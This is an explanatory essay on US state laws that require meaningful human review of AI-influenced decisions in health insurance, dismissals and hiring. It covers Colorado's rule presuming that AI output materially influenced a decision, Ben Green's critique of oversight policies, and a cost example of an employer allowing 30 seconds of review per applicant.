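Two American states apply this approach to health insurance. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can do that, after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and doctor's recommendation.

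Neither law sets a minimum review time. California sets maximum times for insurers to decide, including 72 hours for urgent requests, so the only time limits in its statute encourage speed. But a court can find a review too short, as the judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* did on the facts alleged. An insurer would find it hard to argue that its doctors considered a full medical record in two minutes if its own timing study showed that reading one takes 23.

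State laws like these generally don't apply to private Medicare plans or to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law takes precedence.

#### Dismissals in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies on one "primarily", SmarterArticles explains, a reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. After the decision, the worker must receive a written notice that an automated system was the main basis for it and that a person corroborated it.

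As SmarterArticles describes it, the law lists kinds of evidence but sets no minimum time for review. Its use of the word "corroborate" is also a weakness, because a reviewer who looks only for support will probably find some. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for being slow, and a supervisor confirms this from the same scanner records the software used. The supervisor has learned nothing that could reveal a fault in the scanner or a good reason for the delay.

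The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the law. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120. The penalty alone would make skipping reviews unprofitable only if regulators caught at least about one violation in four. Employers have other reasons to review decisions, including the cost of replacing someone they dismissed by mistake.

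#### Reviews on request in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance and health care. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision that AI materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision and consider the relevant primary evidence available. They must also understand the main factors behind the AI's output and must not "default" to it.

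The definition doesn't mention time, but it comes close to prohibiting automation bias, which the EU only requires people to be aware of. It is hard to establish from one case whether a reviewer has defaulted to the output, for the reasons Laux and Ruschemeier give.

The right to a review also has a large exception, because an organisation must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. An organisation that has too few reviewers could therefore cite the shortage as a reason to refuse. It would have to support the refusal with specific evidence, and a regulator might not accept a shortage the organisation had created.

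### The organisation must prove that the review was real

The rules that Colorado adopted on 19 November 2026 go further, because they start from the assumption that the AI's output mattered. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. If software produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome. The organisation can rebut this with evidence such as the following about the person who decided:

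- They independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output.
- They had "the time reasonably necessary" for that review.
- They had the authority and the expertise to carry it out.
- They made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The reference to time is new. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible lists of evidence, and neither mentioned time. One list did include proof that the reviewer had recorded a judgement before seeing the output, and an organisation whose reviewers do this would still have good evidence of independent review.

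In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that the law has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. A national employer that uses the same software and reviewers everywhere could fall outside California's privacy regulations but still have to comply with Colorado's law.

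#### Is the presumption fair?

Business groups objected to the draft rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the rules could cover a broad range of ordinary business activity. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), people at the October hearing disagreed about cases where an independent reviewer and the AI reach the same answer. Some wanted the law to apply only if the reviewer had relied on the AI.

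Arithmetic supports part of this objection. If the AI is right 95% of the time, careful reviewers who catch 60% of its errors and never wrongly override it will agree with it in 97% of cases, compared with 100% for careless reviewers who accept everything. Agreement in a single case is therefore very weak evidence of whether the AI swayed the reviewer.

But the organisation holds the rosters, logs and timing studies that could show whether a recruiter relied on the score, and a rejected applicant has none of them. If applicants had to prove reliance, they would almost always fail. The presumption also determines only whether the law's duties apply, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

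#### What is in force

Colorado's ADMT Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Attorney General, who alone can bring cases under it, won't enforce it straight away. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the rules become final 20 days after publication. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an order blocking it. The Attorney General can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Organisations have 60 days to fix a violation.

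The statute requires organisations to keep records for at least three years after a decision. The records useful to a review team are largely those an investigator would need to trace a harm.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight is a mistaken approach. In his view, the policies depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people can't do reliably, and they make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. A government agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person takes the blame when the software fails.

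Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The evidence only partly supports Green's first step. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment often failed to correct wrong suggestions, but the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores. It would be more accurate to say that lawmakers require oversight without knowing whether it will work. That weaker claim is enough for the second step, because untested review can make a bad system look safe just as well as useless review can.

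Under Colorado's rules, a signature is no longer enough to prove human review. The organisation must also account for its reviewers' time and authority instead of leaving them to take the blame. However, it can do this even if its reviewers miss most errors. The evidence that Staney quotes covers the conditions of the review but not the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### An employer that allows 30 seconds per applicant

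Imagine an employer that receives 10,000 job applications a year. Its software recommends rejecting 9,000 of them, and recruiters have 30 seconds to confirm or override each recommendation. A timing study shows that it takes four minutes to compare an application with the requirements of the job. The laws above apply in different places and to different decisions, but each kind of requirement can be tried on this employer:

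| Requirement | What the employer can show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes part | A recruiter's name on every rejection | Passes on a literal reading, but at risk if recruiters draw strongly on the score |
| Authority and competence | Training records and the power to override | Probably passes |
| Particular evidence | A log showing that each application was open for 30 seconds | Doubtful |
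| Proof of a real review | Its own timing study | Fails |

Green's criticism fits the first two rows well. The employer can describe its hiring as human-led even though its recruiters have an eighth of the time they need.

An employer that fails to rebut Colorado's presumption can still legally use the 30-second review, but it has to tell applicants about the software, explain each rejection within 30 days and offer a human review on request where that is commercially reasonable. Staney reports that the employer would have to complete the requested review within 45 days and without help from AI. The employer can therefore keep the short review and accept these duties, or pay for a longer review in the hope of avoiding them.

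Suppose 450 of the 9,000 recommended rejections are wrong, and recruiters catch 20% of these errors if they spend 30 seconds on each recommendation, or 60% if they spend four minutes. Suppose also that 3% of rejected applicants ask for a human review, and that each review takes 20 minutes and has an 80% chance of correcting a wrong rejection.

| | 30 seconds each, plus reviews on request | Four minutes each, with proof |
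|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' time per year | 172 hours | 667 hours |
| Applicants still wrongly rejected | About 350 | 180 |
| Explanation and human review on request | Yes | Not required if the employer rebuts the presumption |

Most employers would presumably choose the first option. Reviews on request correct only about nine mistakes, because few people ask for one. Even if wrongly rejected applicants were five times as likely to ask, about 317 of them would still be rejected. Colorado's rules stop this employer from using its recruiters as a defence, but they don't give the recruiters any more time.

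The second option halves the number of mistakes, but a different form of Green's objection still applies. Once the employer has used this better review to rebut the presumption, the 180 people it still wrongly rejects lose any right under this law to an explanation or a second look.

A 30-second limit could also be adequate. If the only question is whether a driver holds the right licence, and the timing study shows that recruiters can check this accurately in 15 seconds, 30 seconds gives them the time reasonably necessary. A rule that set the same minimum number of minutes for every job would waste this employer's money, which is a good reason to prefer Colorado's wording.

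Under Green's proposal, the employer would need to know what share of errors its recruiters catch, a figure that none of these laws clearly requires. A test with 60 planted errors would give a rough estimate and take four hours, at four minutes each.
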